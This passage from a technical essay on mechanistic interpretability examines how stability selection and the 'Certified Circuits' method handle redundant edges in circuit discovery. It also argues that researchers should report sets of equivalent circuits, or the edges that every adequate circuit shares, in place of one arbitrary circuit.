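Redundant edges violate the assumption that the search treats all null edges alike. Suppose a network has 50 pairs like edges 1 and 2, and the null hypothesis for each edge is that patching it alone in the intact network changes nothing. All 100 edges are then null. ACDC keeps one edge from each pair, and the order in which it visits them determines which one. If the order never changes, ACDC keeps the same 50 edges in every draw, and all 50 pass the threshold. The result is 50 false edges, although the bound on the average number is 1.25.

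If the order is random, the search keeps each of the 100 edges about half the time, so none reaches 90%. The stable circuit then lacks all of them and doesn't work. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention the remedy of counting how often the search selects at least one member of a set. Each pair would then score 100%, but the researcher has to know the pairs beforehand.

*Variable selection with error control* (2011) avoids the assumption by drawing the halves in complementary pairs and bounding the number of kept variables that the search would rarely select, whether or not they are noise. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that this version also doesn't need the search to beat random guessing. In the example, the bound is still 1.25, but it now counts kept edges that the search selects from at most 1% of random halves. The 50 edges that ACDC always keeps are not among them, so the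 guarantee holds, but it describes the search rather than the network.

### Certified stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee of this kind for circuits. Their method deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs any circuit search on the rest and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if the search includes it with a probability above $\tau$, certifies it as outside if the search excludes it that often, and otherwise abstains. The theorem states that, with 99.9% confidence, a certified decision stays the same for every dataset within $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

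$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

With the default values for images, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the radius $r$ is 1. At the same $\tau$, a radius of 59 requires deleting about 99% of the examples in each run.

The formula supports a slightly weaker guarantee than the theorem states. Suppose the search includes a component unless one odd example is present. Without that example in the dataset, the method certifies the component. If somebody adds the example, the search includes the component only when random deletion removes that example. This happens 60% of the time, so this single edit makes the method abstain. The formula does ensure that the probability of inclusion stays above one half, so an edit within the radius can't turn a certified inclusion into a certified exclusion.

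On ImageNet, certified circuits for image classes scored 95%, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits, and had about half as many components. But the score tests the circuit for a class only on images of that class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%. The results for GPT-2 Small are easier to interpret. Certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones on familiar prompts with 38% to 75% fewer edges.

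Anani and colleagues write that abstention yields circuits that provably reflect the concept rather than artefacts of the dataset, but the concept does not appear in their theorem. In their example of digital watches, the method abstained from neurons that respond to hands and wrists. If nearly every photograph had shown a wrist, the search would probably have selected those neurons in nearly every run, and the method would have certified them.

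### One mechanism or a set of circuits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that when several explanations fit equally well, researchers report the whole set instead of an arbitrary member. This conflicts with a common view of what interpretability is for. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as a search for explanations that are causal, falsifiable and about what really happens inside the model. On this realist view, researchers who have only a list of incompatible circuits have not finished investigating.

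The realist has a good point about edges 1 and 2. The network has one wiring diagram, in which either edge is enough, and the tie appears only because the researcher asked for the smallest circuit that works. Ties between algorithms, such as those in the XOR networks, are harder to dismiss. Preferring the simpler explanation may not help, because two explanations can be mirror images of each other and equally simple. A realist then needs interventions for which the candidates predict different results. If none exist, the evidence can't support the claim that one of the candidates is the true mechanism.

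Whether it is useful to report a set of circuits depends on the developer's goal. Any faithful circuit is enough to predict the model's behaviour on similar prompts. To remove a harmful behaviour, however, the developer has to know the alternatives, because ablating edge 1 leaves edge 2 able to produce the same behaviour.

Summarising circuits by the edges they all share avoids a list that could be far too long to read, but it can leave out something essential. The circuit with edge 1 and the circuit with edge 2 share neither edge, so this summary would omit both. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions achieved only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, whereas those common to at least three recovered nearly all of it. A majority vote would still misrepresent edges 1 and 2, because it would keep whichever one the search happened to favour.

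A better report would list the edges that every adequate circuit needs and add "at least one of edges 1 and 2". Such a report is short, and a developer can act on it. Researchers can also test it on fresh prompts, where patching edge 1 or edge 2 alone should leave the behaviour intact and patching both should destroy it.
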